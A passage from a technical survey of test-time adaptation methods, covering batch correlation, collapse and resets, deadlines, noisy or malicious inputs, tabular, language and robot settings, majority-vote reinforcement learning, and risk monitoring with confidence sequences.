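B_eff = B / (1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)),

where B is the actual batch size and ϱ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the dependence fades. (They assume that the dependence between batches i steps apart is at most ϱⁱ, and apply the same rate within a batch.) For a batch of 64 images, ϱ = 0.01 gives an effective size of 44, ϱ = 0.25 gives about 13, and ϱ = 0.81 gives less than 2. The formula comes from an upper bound on the variance, so the real loss of information may be smaller.

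A correlated batch usually contains too many images of one class, which biases the update. This is more serious than noise, which would average out over a long stream. In the earlier example with cars at −1, lorries at +1 and a threshold of 0, suppose each class has a standard deviation of 0.5. The unadapted model gets 2.3% of images wrong. In a batch with 90% lorries, the mean is 0.8, and subtracting it moves the lorries to 0.2. The model then misclassifies 34% of the lorries as cars, and its overall error rate is 31%.

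The same bias can affect the entropy gradient. On standard image benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found that Tent's gradient was, on average, positively aligned with the gradient of the task loss, and Tent improved accuracy on all fifteen corruptions. When test streams had strong temporal correlation, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. They trace the study of such streams to NOTE, a method Gong and colleagues published in 2022.

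Weaker correlation can do little harm. When Lim and colleagues reordered the ImageNet-C stream so that the class mix varied over time, EATA's accuracy fell only from 47.81% to 47.54%. ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, so even an unbalanced batch may contain many of them, which would limit the bias.

Some methods benefit from correlation. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces StatA, which adapts CLIP's predictions jointly over a batch. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, StatA raised average accuracy over eleven datasets from 58.7% to 64.1% when each batch contained a moderate number of classes, and to 61.8% when it contained a very large number. On the aircraft dataset, StatA gained 1.6 points with a moderate number of classes but lost 2.2 with a very large number. Huang and colleagues found that most other CLIP methods stayed close to the unadapted model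 on correlated streams, neither collapsing nor benefiting from the correlation.

Mixed batches cause a different problem, because no single correction suits all the images. In the earlier example, with cars at −1 and lorries at +1, suppose half the images come from a new camera that adds 2 to the feature. Its cars are then at 1 and its lorries at 3. The unadapted model misclassifies nearly all of the new camera's cars, or about a quarter of all images. Subtracting the batch mean of 1 moves the new camera's cars and the old camera's lorries to 0. The model then gets about half of each group wrong, so the error rate is still about a quarter. If each camera's images arrived in separate batches, the same update would correct nearly all of these errors.

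### Settings that depend on labels

Choosing hyperparameters with target labels can also inflate a benchmark result. Huang and colleagues found a gap of 5.3 points between the best and worst learning rates they tried for TPT, and 7.1 points for TPS. Each gap is larger than that method's average gain on natural shifts.

The best settings for one stream may be poor for another. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) found that methods that change the network lost much of their accuracy when tuned on one scenario and used on others. LAME, which corrects only the outputs, was much less sensitive. Sreeram and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues, in their 2023 benchmark TTAB, also criticised methods for being sensitive to their settings and to the choice of source model.

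A longer stream can turn an acceptable setting into a harmful one, because every extra batch brings another update. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times. Tent's settings were then chosen with a label-free criterion that had worked well on the original stream. With those settings, Tent got 28.68% right, about 25 points below the unadapted model's 53.55%. Using labels to choose the best settings would have given 60.36%, about 7 points above the unadapted model.

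### How errors build up into collapse

A longer stream is dangerous because wrong predictions affect later updates. The earlier two-class example, in which Tent adjusts only an offset b added to every score, can show when this feedback dominates. Suppose a batch contains a lorry with score c and a car with score −c. An image with score z and predicted lorry probability p pushes b towards its predicted class with strength |z|·p(1 − p). This strength increases until |z| reaches about 1.54, where confidence is 82%, and then decreases.

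If c is 3, the model is 95% confident about both images. If b then drifts to 0.1, the scores become 3.1 and −2.9. The lorry image pushes b up with a strength of 0.128 and the car image pushes it down with a strength of 0.143, so b returns towards zero.

If a corruption has reduced c to 1, the model is 73% confident. The same drift gives scores of 1.1 and −0.9. The lorry image then pushes the offset b up with strength 0.206 and the car image pushes it down with strength 0.185, so b keeps rising. Once b exceeds 1, the model classifies the car as a lorry too, and both images push b up. An update that corrected small errors on clear images therefore amplifies them on ambiguous ones. Real networks also adjust scales, which can make both predictions confident before the offset grows out of control. So the example shows how a collapse can begin, but we can't use it to predict when one will.

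Pseudo-labelling has the same weakness, and Hu and colleagues warn that false pseudo-labels can significantly reduce performance. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hoang and colleagues that self-training can collapse on a mixture of normal distributions.

Accuracy can be good at first and fall later. Huang and colleagues ran TPT without its usual reset after every image and measured accuracy over successive windows of 500 images. TPT performed well in the first window, but its accuracy dropped below 10% within four windows and ended near 3%. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in Tent, EATA or normalisation re-estimation over 256 batches, even though the corruptions changed and the model was never reset. Their corruptions may have been too easy, or their stream too short; Lim and colleagues followed models for up to 110,000 batches.

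### Resets on long streams

Lim and colleagues ran most of their long tests on Continually Changing Corruptions, a benchmark with three difficulty levels in which one corruption gradually fades into another. They compared methods with and without Press and colleagues' periodic resets. ETA is EATA without its penalty.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, unadapted | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
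| ETA | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA with periodic resets | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |
| ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), unadapted | 54.92% | 41.74% | 14.83% |
| ETA | 45.07% | 33.71% | 1.22% |
| ETA with periodic resets | 59.99% | 50.50% | 23.27% |
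| ROID | 60.85% | 52.19% | 14.30% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 61.48% | 53.55% | 28.09% |

On the vision transformer, ETA was less accurate than the unadapted model at every difficulty level, but with periodic resets it was more accurate at every level. On the ResNet-50, ETA with resets also beat more elaborate continual methods. On the easy, medium and hard streams, CoTTA reached 17.50%, 9.83% and 1.52% accuracy, and SAR reached 37.94%, 22.25% and 2.03%. CoTTA was well below the unadapted model on the easy and medium streams, despite its averaged teacher and random restoration of weights.

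The newer architecture, a transformer, did not prevent collapse. Without adaptation, it was far more accurate than the ResNet-50, so collapse could also reduce its accuracy by more. REM, a 2025 method, had the highest accuracy of any method tested on the transformer's easy and medium streams, at 66.16% and 57.99%. On the hard stream, its accuracy fell to 10.97%, below that of the unadapted transformer.

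Periodic resets can discard useful updates. When Lim and colleagues repeated a cycle of four corruptions 20 times, ROID's accuracy in the last cycle was 38.02% without resets and 35.75% with them. The timing of resets also matters. In a version of the hard stream where corruptions lasted for random periods, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 16.51% to 15.99%.

Lim and colleagues propose adaptive resets as a remedy. The system resets when its predictions concentrate on fewer classes than they recently did, starting with the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. Both the timing and the choice of layers helped. In one set of runs, the full method reached 21.36% on hard streams, compared with 17.16% when resets followed a fixed schedule and 15.99% when every reset restored the whole model. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a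 small part of one hard stream and used them for all datasets. This is more realistic than tuning for each dataset, but it may favour the method on the hard streams, where it gained most.

Even with adaptive resets, the ResNet-50 misclassified almost four in five images on the hard stream, so the operator should withdraw it under almost any error tolerance.

### Predictions with a deadline

Accuracy tests usually let the system finish each update before the next batch arrives. A camera or a robot may not wait, and Sreeram and colleagues measure what happens then. In their strictest scenario, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses any that it has no time to process. If it serves a share s of the batches, the adapted model beats the unadapted one only if

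accuracy on the served batches > unadapted accuracy / s.

Suppose the unadapted model keeps up with the stream and gets 70% right. If updating the model makes the system miss every second batch, it would need 140% accuracy on the remaining batches to match that, so no method that slow can help.

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods with a ResNet-50 on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, each in 16 scenarios with different time constraints. CMF, which won most often without time limits, lost to another method in 211 of the 240 comparisons. They call these changes in ranking "rank instability", a term that does not refer to collapse.

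The extra computing time varies widely by method. In tests on CLIP by Huang and colleagues, TPT took 0.35 seconds per image, while DiffTPT, which generates altered copies of each image with a separate image model, took 21 seconds.

### Unrelated and malicious inputs

In a shared system, one person's images can change the predictions for another's, even without bad intent. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mixed unrelated images, from outside the known classes, into a stream of difficult photographs. It scored each method by combining its accuracy on the known-class images with its success in recognising the unrelated ones. Unadapted CLIP scored 47.53. Tent scored 48.06 when only known-class images updated the model and 47.10 when all images did, so the unrelated images wiped out its small gain.

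An attacker can choose inputs that do much more damage, because adaptation lets each input influence the shared model. In a balanced batch of 64 images, with cars at −1 and lorries at +1, an attacker might replace one image with an input whose feature value is 64. This raises the batch mean to about 1, which moves the lorries to 0, and the model gets about half of them wrong. If the system carries its adapted parameters forward, a malicious input can also affect people whose images arrive later.

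One defence against malicious test samples is to make the shared statistics less sensitive to extreme values. MedBN, which Zhang and colleagues cite in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, does this by using the median of a batch in place of the mean. As long as ordinary images are in the majority, no extreme input can pull the median outside the range of their values. This limits the damage, but if the ordinary values form two clusters, as the cars and lorries do, a few malicious inputs may still move the median from one cluster to the other. Using the median also does not protect the entropy gradient from malicious inputs.

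Adapting to each image separately, with a reset in between, gives stronger protection. The unadapted model has the same protection at no cost.

### Whether the size of the shift predicts the benefit

For a given type of corruption, adaptation usually helps more as severity increases. Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C rose from 4 points at the lowest severity to 25 at the highest, and it also removed a larger share of the errors.

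The relation no longer holds when the shift becomes extreme. On the long streams with the ResNet-50, ETA gained 9.4 points at the easy level and 2.2 at the medium level, but lost 1.0 at the hard level. ROID on the vision transformer gained 5.9 points at the easy level and 10.5 at the medium level, but lost 0.5 at the hard level. Severe corruption creates more errors for an update to correct, but it also makes the model's own predictions, which guide the update, less reliable.

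Severity is an even poorer guide when comparing different types of shift. Unadapted CLIP loses about 9.5 points of accuracy on the natural variants of ImageNet and 41 on the corruptions. TPT gains 2.71 points on the natural variants and 0.04 on the corruptions, while DeYO gains 0.66 on the natural variants and 9.47 on the corruptions. An operator who knew only how far accuracy had dropped could not tell which method to use, or whether either was worth using.

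The theory of Zhou and colleagues gives the size of the shift a similarly modest role. They study the *recovery time* τ, the number of batches a model needs after a shift before its task loss stays within ε of a target with high probability. For a simple gradient method, τ is at most proportional to

[C / (B α² ε)] · ln((Δ + ε)/ε),

where B is the batch size, C = B/B_eff is the correction for correlated images, α is the agreement between the gradients and Δ limits the size of the shift. With ε = 0.01, raising Δ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the bound by 1.9. Halving α multiplies it by 4. Their lower bound, which applies to any method that sees only noisy gradients of the proxy loss, does not contain Δ at all, provided the shift is large enough to require adaptation.

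In practice, a severe shift may reduce α, so the size of the shift can still matter indirectly. The bound also requires the bias ζ to be small. The target is the loss of the lowest-entropy model near the source parameters. That model may be worse than the unadapted one, so a short recovery time does not prove that adaptation helped.

Frequent shifts are a problem even when the model recovers from each one. If a stream of T batches contains K shifts and each recovery takes up to τ batches, the share of time the model misses its target is at most roughly (K + 1)τ/T plus the permitted failure probability. With a shift every 100 batches and a recovery time of 50, the model may miss its target about half the time.

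| Condition | Effect compared with the unadapted model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe corruption, large shuffled batches | Large gain | Tent +24.93 points on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 (Guha Majumdar and Saha) |
| Very mild change in brightness | Small loss | Tent −1.14 points (Guha Majumdar and Saha) |
| Shuffled batches of 32 | Most of the gain remains | Normalisation re-estimation +13.8 points, compared with +15.1 for batches of 512 (Guha Majumdar and Saha) |
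| Natural variants of ImageNet | Little or moderate gain, depending on the method | DeYO +0.66 points and TPS +5.81 on CLIP (Huang and colleagues) |
| Specialised classes, SigLIP | Usually a loss | Six of seven methods below the unadapted model (Sheng and colleagues) |
| Strong temporal correlation | Collapse | Tent's gradient points the wrong way (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Changing class mix, 1,000 classes | Large gain remains | EATA 47.54%, unadapted 18.01% (Lim and colleagues) |
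| Label-free tuning on a lengthened stream | Large loss | Tent 28.68%, unadapted 53.55% (Cygert and colleagues) |
| Hard long stream, no resets | Collapse | ETA 1.22%, unadapted vision transformer 14.83% (Lim and colleagues) |
| Hard long stream, periodic resets | Gain | ETA 23.27%, unadapted vision transformer 14.83% (Lim and colleagues) |
| Unrelated images in the stream | Small gain disappears | Tent 47.10, unadapted CLIP 47.53 on a combined score (*Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*) |

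## Tabular, language and robot models

Many image methods depend on properties of photographs or of the networks that classify them. A photograph of a lorry still shows a lorry after a slight colour change, and batch-normalisation layers contain statistics that a system can update. Tables, text and robot control often lack such properties. Researchers in these areas also tend to give the model more feedback than standard TTA allows, such as labelled examples, task outcomes or an expert's corrections, so their results are hard to compare directly with those for images.

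### Tabular data

In tabular data, each input is a row of values, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts. *AdapTable* (2024) notes that gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small sets of yes/no rules, suit such data better than deep networks do. A standard tree model has no normalisation layers to re-estimate, and its predictions change in jumps, so Tent's gradient steps won't work on it either. MEMO's altered copies of an input also have no obvious counterpart in tabular data, because even a small change in an applicant's debts could change the right decision.

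Output correction still works, since it uses only the predicted probabilities. AdapTable combines it with a calibrator that adjusts the model's confidence in its predictions. The method's only feedback is unlabelled target rows. To justify the approach, *AdapTable* cites TableShift, a benchmark of 15 classification tasks in which accuracy tended to fall more when class frequencies changed more.

That correlation does not show which kind of shift caused the drops. Suppose 10% of low-income borrowers and 2% of high-income borrowers default, and half of all applicants have low incomes, so the overall default rate is 6%. The rate could rise to 8% because the share of low-income applicants grows to 75%, or because a recession raises the two groups' default rates to 13% and 3%. In the first case, a model that predicted the right probabilities before the change is still right, and correcting for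 class frequencies would make its predictions wrong. In the second, its predictions are too low for both groups, but the unlabelled rows look the same as before.

The second case is a conditional shift. There is reason to expect such shifts in tables, because a table can leave out information that affects the label. A loan application omits the state of the economy, for example, whereas a photograph of a lorry contains nearly everything needed to label it. TableShift's correlation cannot measure how often conditional shifts occur, because class frequencies can change with or without one. Evidence that TTA helps on tables is limited. AdapTable names only one earlier method designed for tables, TabLog, which works only with certain model architectures. On the Covertype forest data, unchecked updates raised the error rate.

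### Training a language model on text or on its prompt

Test-time training of a language model can use unlabelled text, because the model predicts each word from the words before it and the next word in the text is the correct answer. In 2024 work that Wakayama cites, Hardt and Sun train a model on the texts most similar to the one it has to handle. Better word prediction need not improve performance on the main task, as with the rotation task for images. For example, a model that trains on old medical notes gets better at predicting old medical advice, which may be wrong.

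Other methods train on worked examples in the prompt. For each example, the system hides the answer, predicts it from the other examples, and records the error, called a residual. It then adjusts some of the parameters to reduce the residuals. These methods go beyond standard TTA because the examples include their correct answers.

Wakayama's theory covers this labelled setting. Its simplest case shows when an update reduces the Bayes gap, the avoidable part of the squared error. Suppose the model's prediction needs an unknown correction f, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of τ² across tasks. The prompt gives only a noisy residual, r = f + noise, where the noise has a variance of σ². Each gradient step closes a fraction ρ of the remaining distance to r, so after T steps the system has applied a correction of

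g·r, where g = 1 − (1 − ρ)^T.

The expected squared error is then

(1 − g)²τ² + g²σ².

The first term comes from the part of the correction the update has missed, and the second from the noise it has fitted. Their sum is smallest at g\* = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where only the unavoidable error is left. For any other g, the Bayes gap is (g − g\*)²(τ² + σ²), so updating beats leaving the model alone if 0 < g < 2g\*.

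With τ² = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the expected errors are:

| Steps | Share of the residual applied | Clean prompt (σ² = 1) | Noisy prompt (σ² = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.29 | 3.91 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.80 | 7.67 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.00 | 12.00 |

Seven steps are almost ideal for the clean prompt but nearly double the error on the noisy one. No fixed number can be best for both, and Wakayama suggests this is why test-time training is so sensitive to the number of steps.

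The theory's rule is to adapt for the number of steps that makes the observed residuals most probable under a Gaussian model. If the prompt provides many residuals of the simple kind above, g is about 1 − σ²/s, where s is their mean square. On average s is τ² + σ², which is 5 for the clean prompt and 16 for the noisy one, so the rule gives 0.8 and 0.25, the best values of g in the two cases. The rule requires a good estimate of the noise, and with few examples s may be far from its average.

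Wakayama also proves a PAC-Bayes bound for this choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score that the rule minimises is higher on new residuals than on the observed ones by at most

√(v(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where N is the number of candidate step counts, n is the number of examples and v depends on how well the Gaussian model fits. With 20 candidates, ten examples, v = 1 and δ = 0.05, this allowance is 0.77, and it takes 1,000 examples to bring it down to 0.077. The bound applies to the fit to residuals and does not guarantee a lower error on the question that the user asked.

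Which parameters to change depends on that question as well as on the prompt. Suppose the system can change only one of two parameters, and the prompt explains 3.2 units of variance in the first parameter's ideal correction and 1.0 in the second's. If the answer's squared sensitivity to the second parameter is ten times its squared sensitivity to the first, changing the second reduces the expected error by 1.0, while changing the first reduces it by only 0.32. The system should therefore change the second parameter, even though changing the first would fit the prompt better.

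Wakayama tested both ideas on distilgpt2, a small language model, which had to add a hidden number to a digit and give the last digit of the sum. Each prompt had ten worked examples, and in the noisy prompts more than half the answers were at risk of random replacement. Over 2,000 tasks, the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.0747 without an update, 0.0734 with a fixed eight steps, and 0.0719 when the system chose the number of steps for each prompt. The first and last figures correspond to typical (root-mean-square) errors of 2.46 and 2.41 digits. The differences are statistically significant but very small. In a second experiment, selecting the parts of the network that best fitted the prompt often failed to improve the answers, but selection that took the question into account worked better than random selection.

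The theory assumes that updates are small and that the model responds to them almost linearly. It does not cover entropy minimisation or training on the model's own answers, where the residuals would contain systematic errors.

### Reinforcement learning from majority votes

*TTRL* (2025) introduces a method that trains a language model on its own answers to unlabelled questions, such as maths problems. The method has four steps:

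1. The model generates many responses to a question.
2. The system takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. Each response that gives this answer earns a reward, and the others do not.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the rewarded responses more likely.

The model never receives a correct answer, so this is unlabelled adaptation, closely related to pseudo-labelling. To save computation, the system can vote over all the responses and then train on only a sample of them. *TTRL* reports improvements over the unadapted model, including for reasoning models that had already undergone compute-intensive training.

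The reward is only as good as the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. If each response is correct with a probability above one half, a large enough vote gives the correct answer, and if the probability is below one half, a large enough vote gives the wrong one. The chance that the majority is right works out as follows:

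| Chance that one response is right | 5 responses | 25 responses | 101 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

When a question has two possible answers and the model usually picks the wrong one, generating more responses makes the majority-vote label more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of responses are correct, the correct answer wins easily when the mistakes are all different, but loses when 35% of responses make the same mistake.

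Training then makes a wrong majority larger. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the system rewards the wrong one. The expected reward is 1 − p, and its derivative with respect to the score z is −p(1 − p), so every update lowers z. Starting from p = 40%, two steps of size 1 reduce p to 34% and then 30%. Eventually the model almost never gives the correct answer, so later votes are unlikely to recover it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss of correct answers and criticises earlier work for treating wrong pseudo-labels as a static problem when the problem grows during training.

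Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose there are 100 two-answer questions, and the model answers 70 of them correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training on each question made the model always give its initial majority answer, and didn't affect other questions, accuracy would rise to 70%. But an operator could get the same 70% without changing any parameters, by taking a majority vote over many responses from the unadapted model, so the vote is a stricter baseline than a single response. In a real model the questions share parameters, so training on one can improve or damage the answers to another.

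In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the majority-vote rewards during such training and found that most errors were rewards for incorrect responses. The voting rule explains much of this. Rewards are wrong only when the majority answer is wrong. In that case, the incorrect responses that are rewarded outnumber the correct ones that are not, because otherwise the correct answer would have won or tied.

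Their remedy, TRUER, uses a limited set of labelled source questions to train a separate model, the rectifier, to tell correct answers from popular ones. Training gives extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. TRUER then freezes the rectifier and uses it to correct the rewards on new questions. It beat ordinary majority voting in every configuration tested. The operator has to assume that the rectifier can still identify correct answers after the shift, much as output correction depends on a classifier's pattern of mistakes staying the same. Other methods check answers with external tools, such as a program that verifies a calculation, which gives the model information that its votes do not contain.

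### A language model that can decline to answer

A language model can also act as a classifier by picking one option from a list, such as the topic of a customer's message. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, under distribution shift. The unadapted small model got 73.3% right on familiar tasks and 18.4% on Banking77, which has 77 kinds of customer request. Even after fine-tuning on the familiar tasks, the small model was wrong on 30–60% of the answers in its most confident 5%, on both Banking77 and a set of financial news topics. Entropy minimisation would be a poor choice on these tasks because it relies on confident predictions being mostly right.

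Their system, SHIFT-JEV, uses labels both to decide when to abstain and to update the model. It estimates the risk of each answer from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options, and abstains unless the estimate is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, it tests candidates from strictest to most permissive, stops at the first failure, and uses the last one that passed. A candidate passes if, on held-out labelled data, a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered inputs is below the target. For a 10% target, 22 answers with no mistakes are enough to pass, as are 38 with one mistake. A 5% target requires at least 45 answers with no mistakes.

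This bounds the error rate on new data from the same distribution as the held-out data, but not under an unseen shift. Saeed and colleagues therefore counted how often the error rate exceeded 10% in nine shifted settings, with three training runs for each:

| Abstention rule | Small model: tests above 10% | Small model: inputs answered | Large model: tests above 10% | Large model: inputs answered |
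|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Simpler learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |

The learned scores broke the limit less often than the other rules, but SHIFT-JEV's extra components added little to the simpler score. With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV answered none of the shifted inputs with the small model and 1.4% with the large one, so its lack of violations at that level is very weak evidence that it can stay within the limit.

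The system also checks for shifts in the input stream. When only the class frequencies changed, detectors that used confidence or internal features detected the shift in at most 1% of streams. A test of predicted-class frequencies detected it in 95% of streams with the small model and 99% with the large one, after about 36 inputs. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

When a labelled batch arrives from a new distribution, SHIFT-JEV trains an updated model on 300 examples and on stored examples from earlier distributions. It compares the updated and current models on 80 held-out examples, using a sign test on those that only one of the two models gets right. The test gives the probability of a result at least this good for the updated model if each model were equally likely to be the correct one on each of these examples. The system accepts the update if this probability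 is below 10% and accuracy on earlier distributions has fallen by no more than 5 points. For example, if an update corrects 12 answers and makes 6 others wrong, accuracy rises by 7.5 points, but the system rejects the update because the probability is 11.9%.

Saeed and colleagues tested this on Banking77, a control stage with no shift, the financial news topics, and CLINC150, where half the requests fit none of the offered categories. In all three runs with the small model, the system accepted the three useful updates and rejected the control update. Final accuracy averaged 70.5%, compared with 66.3–68.1% for five standard methods that always update. The acceptance test accounted for only about 1.2 points of the gain, most of which came from how the system trained the model.

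With the large model, the system rejected the financial news update in every run because 80 examples were too few to confirm gains of 2.5–7.5 points. It ended at 79.9%, while the methods that always update reached 80.3–81.2%. As with the certificates for excess risk, a test that reliably blocks useless updates also blocks some that would have helped.

The protection for earlier distributions is weaker than the sign test because each stage allows a measured loss of up to 5 points, and these losses could add up. The experiments showed no such decline, and accuracy on earlier tasks tended to improve slightly. An accepted update can also leave the model short of the target. The small model's accuracy on Banking77 rose from about 19% to 55%, but in the run that Saeed and colleagues examined after adaptation, no threshold passed for a 10% error rate, so the system still declined every Banking77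 request.

### Robots that ask for help

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) adapts such models without changing their parameters. At each decision, its system, R2-VLA, retrieves four similar moments from a memory of expert demonstrations and gives them to the model as examples. A small additional network predicts how far the model's proposed action is from what an expert would do. If the predicted distance exceeds a threshold λ, an expert chooses the action instead. The system can later add the expert's corrections to its memory.

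The feedback thus includes demonstrations, corrections and, for setting the threshold, whether whole tasks succeeded. Liu and colleagues run the robot on N calibration episodes with each of K candidate thresholds and count the failures, F. If the highest acceptable failure rate is ε, a threshold passes when

Pr(B ≤ F) ≤ δ/K,

where B is the number of failures that N episodes would produce at a failure rate of exactly ε. Dividing δ by K allows for the number of candidates tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true failure rate of at most ε on tasks from the same distribution. The system then picks the passing threshold that asked for the least help during calibration.

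The experiments used ten thresholds, 200 calibration episodes and δ = 0.05. For a failure limit of 20%, a threshold passes with at most 25 failures, or 12.5%. With 50 episodes, it would pass with at most two. A smaller calibration set therefore requires a more cautious threshold. For one of the models, π₀-FAST, increasing the set from 50 to 400 episodes reduced the expert's share of decisions from 55.1% to 45.9%, with almost no change in the success rate.

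Liu and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Model | Success with no expert | Success with R2-VLA | Success with help at random moments | Expert's share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 54.9% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 60.3% | 33.3% |

The comparison with random help shows that the predicted uncertainty is useful, since the expert made the same share of decisions in both cases. Success reached the target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. In the twelfth it was 78.9%, just below the target of 80%. However, the targets for the long tasks were only 35–40%, so a robot that met its target could still fail more often than it succeeded.

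For π₀-FAST, three task groups had a target success rate of 80%, which a threshold can pass only with a success rate of at least 87.5% on the 200 calibration episodes. In the evaluation, the success rates in these groups were between 78.9% and 83.2%. Chance could explain one such drop but probably not all three. The evaluation episodes may have been harder than the calibration episodes, a difference the guarantee does not cover. The simulated expert had also trained on demonstrations from the evaluation set, so its help may have been better than a robot would get in a new setting.

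When the system adds corrections to its memory, the robot's behaviour changes and the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate with fresh episodes after every memory update and divide δ among the rounds. In the simulations with π₀-FAST, success rose and requests for help fell as the memory grew. But testing ten thresholds on 200 episodes each takes 2,000 episodes per round. At one minute per episode, a physical robot would need about 33 hours of supervised trials after each update, and some failures in those trials could cause damage.

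## Monitoring an adapting model and deciding when to stop

An operator can retest a robot each time someone adds corrections to its memory, but retesting is impractical when a method such as Tent changes the model after every batch. Risk monitoring tracks the average risk of every version that has made predictions and raises an alarm when strong evidence shows that this average is too high.

### An alarm that allows constant checking

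*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents such a monitor for a model that does not change. The monitor needs the correct labels for the model's predictions, though they may arrive late, and it is meant to ignore harmless shifts. In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits coped with some corruptions but consistently failed when the digits were shifted within the image, which hardly affects a human reader. A test for any change in the inputs could also raise an alarm for the corruptions the network coped with.

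The alarm sounds after batch t if

L_t > U + ε.

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the source risk, and ε is the increase the operator will accept, so the tolerance is the source risk plus ε. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the *running risk*,

R̄_t = (1/t) Σ_k R(f_k; P_k), for k = 1 to t,

where f_k is the model that handled batch k and P_k is the distribution of that batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas used the same model throughout. Schirmer and colleagues extended the test to a model that adapts.

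An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size, fixed in advance. If the operator recomputes it after every batch, it has many chances to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated continuous checking of a bound with a nominal 10% failure rate, and the share of runs with at least one failure quickly exceeded 10%.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability:

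Pr(R̄_t ≥ L_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α_test.

If the running risk never exceeds the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if L_t is too high at some point or U is too low. The probability of ever having a false alarm is therefore at most α_test + α_source, however long the stream is, where α_source is the chance that U is too low. The loss must be bounded and the inputs independent, although their distribution may keep changing. The guarantee does not cover consecutive video frames, because they are not independent.

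Suppose the source model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled source examples wrong, and ε is 5 percentage points. With α_source = 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.3 points to the observed 10%, so U is 14.3% and the alarm sounds when L_t passes 19.3%. A simple confidence sequence for α_test = 2.5% subtracts

0.0215 × (1 + 1,000/n)

from the observed error rate after n labelled inputs. If the adapting model is wrong 30% of the time from the start, the alarm sounds after about 250 inputs, when the allowance has fallen to 10.7 points. At an error rate of 25% it takes about 600 inputs.

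An error rate of 18% is above the tolerance of 15%, but it would probably never set off the alarm, because 1,000 source examples leave too much uncertainty about the source risk. With 10,000 source examples, U would be 11.4% and the alarm line 16.4%. The simple sequence would still miss an error rate of 18%, because its allowance never falls below 2.15 points. Schirmer and colleagues use a tighter sequence that accounts for the variance of the losses.

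### Good performance can delay the alarm

The running risk is an average over the whole deployment, so earlier successes can hide a recent failure. Suppose the model in the example has a 10% error rate for 2,000 inputs, then partially collapses and its error rate rises to 30%. The running risk passes the 15% tolerance about 670 inputs later, and the alarm sounds after about 2,900. If the model had worked well for 20,000 inputs, the alarm would take about 27,000 more. This delay is a serious weakness when monitoring adapting models, which can work well for a long time before they fail.

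One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any test does. The recent tests exclude old successes that would delay an alarm. But this removes the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the error probability of each test. With δ = 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 steps, and a guarantee of 10,000 steps requires δ = 0.01%.

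*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a change detector to the same problem, with an expected delay that is shorter when the increase in risk is larger. Schirmer and colleagues suggest this weaker guarantee for applications where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

### What an alarm establishes

If the alarm is correct, the models that made the predictions had an average risk above the tolerance. L_t therefore concerns the risk actually incurred on one stream, whereas the lower risk over a credal set is the best case among possible targets.

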